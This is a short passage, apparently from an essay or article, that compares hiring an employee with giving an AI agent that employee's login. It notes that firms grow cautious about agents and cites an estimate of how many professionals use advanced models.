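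Both men have a point, because they are describing different purchases. A firm can check a new employee's references and hold the employee responsible for mistakes, but it has no such assurance when it gives an agent the employee's login, and the incidents of 2026 have probably made its security staff more cautious. In October 2026, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy estimated that about 20 million people used the most advanced models professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics, and said that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit.
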